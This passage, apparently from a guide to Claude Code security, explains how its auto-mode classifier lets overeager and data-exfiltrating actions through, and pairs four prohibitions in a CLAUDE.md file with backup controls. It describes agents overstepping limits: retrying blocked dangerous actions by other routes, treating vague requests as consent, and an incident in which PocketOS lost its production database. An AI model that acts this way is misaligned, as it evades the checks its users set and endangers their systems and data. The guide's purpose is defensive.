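| 52 real overeager actions | Lets a dangerous action through | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out | Lets a dangerous action through | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes about 95% of the unnecessary blocks but lets through roughly three times as many dangerous actions. The trade is deliberate, because a mode that blocked one harmless call in twelve would be hard to work with.

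The 17% figure matters most to a developer worried about accidents, but it is also the least certain. It comes from only 52 actions, so the true rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%. The set contains actions that an employee refused or that someone flagged later, so it leaves out any that nobody noticed. Anthropic also used it to tune the first stage, which could make the results look better than they would on new cases.

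In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" is asking for work on a proposed change, not authorising a forced push. Anthropic tried to correct this by changing the classifier's instructions but found no fix that was worth its side effects. The classifier is also poorly suited to catching harmful instructions that the user supplies unknowingly, because it uses the user's messages to decide what is allowed.

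Suppose 10 of 10,000 calls are dangerous. At the published rates, the classifier would block about eight of them and let two through. It would also block about 40 harmless calls, so five out of six blocks would be false alarms. A false alarm usually leads to one more attempt, because the agent receives the reason for the block and looks for another way.

Repeated attempts are a problem when the block was correct. If an agent tried three versions of a dangerous action and the classifier's errors were independent, there would be a 43% chance that at least one got through. Real errors probably aren't independent, but the figure shows why Claude Code also limits the number of attempts. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, it stops and asks the user, or ends the run if it was started with `claude -p`.

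Auto mode is clearly safer than skipping all prompts. Anthropic concedes that it may be less safe than reading every prompt carefully, and doesn't recommend it as a replacement for careful review on high-stakes infrastructure.

### Four prohibitions and their controls

Suppose the online shop's `CLAUDE.md` contains four prohibitions. Each needs a different main control, and a second one for what the first leaves uncovered:

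| Written prohibition | Main control | Second control |
|---|---|---|
| Never publish the package | Deny rule | No publishing token within the agent's reach |
| Never commit a secret | A scanner that git runs at every commit | Another scan on the server |
| Contact only approved hosts | Sandbox with a strict list of hosts | Rules for the tools outside the sandbox |
| Ask before changing production data | Hook, or an ask rule if the prompt should always appear | A credential that can't change production data |

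#### Never publish the package

The deny rule `Bash(npm publish *)` causes little inconvenience, because releases are rare and the developer can run the command by hand. It doesn't block a release script that publishes the package as one of its steps.

Blocking the sandbox's access to the package registry would stop the script, but it would normally also stop npm from downloading packages, because both use the same host. If the agent has no publishing token, the registry rejects the upload however the agent requests it. The developer then has to supply the token for each release.

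#### Never commit a secret

A permission rule can allow or refuse `git commit`, but it can't inspect the files. A Claude Code hook could run a scanner first, but agents often stage and commit files in one compound command. The hook runs before that command starts, so a scanner that checks only staged files would find nothing yet. Git's own pre-commit script is a better place for the scanner because it runs after the files are staged. The script also covers commits the developer makes.

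The main drawback is false alarms. Dhuri searched the agents' code for text that looked like secrets and got 29 results, of which 28 were invented test values and one was a username. A developer who sees many such warnings may start to ignore them, as with permission prompts. A scanner can also miss a password that looks like an ordinary word. Users can skip git's pre-commit scripts, so the second scan belongs on the server, where the agent can't turn it off.

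#### Contact only approved hosts

The allow rule `WebFetch(domain:github.com)` lets Claude Code's web tool fetch pages from GitHub and adds the domain to the sandbox's list of allowed domains. The list alone doesn't block other hosts. When a sandboxed command needs a new host, Claude Code prompts the user or, in auto mode, leaves the decision to the classifier. According to Yan, blocking all other hosts also requires the `strictAllowlist` setting or an equivalent restriction by the organisation.

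With a strict list, commands fail when a tool needs an unlisted host, so somebody has to maintain the list. Approved hosts can receive data, so an agent allowed to contact GitHub could still upload the shop's code to the wrong place there. MCP servers run outside the sandbox and need their own rules.

#### Ask before changing production data

An ask rule for `npx prisma migrate *` prompts for every database, including the local one. The hook above limits the prompts to the cases that matter. The rule and the hook match only commands the developer anticipated, so they can miss other routes, such as the web request through which PocketOS lost its production database.

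In auto mode, the classifier may classify such a request as dangerous, but it normally blocks or allows an action without asking the user. It may also treat a vague user request as permission. The prohibition requires a person's decision, so a read-only credential for the agent, like the one suggested for `terraform plan`, is a better second control.

This slows down urgent repairs, and it works only if the agent can't find the developer's own credential. The agent can still read customer records and copy them into the conversation. If that matters too, the agent shouldn't have any access to the production database.
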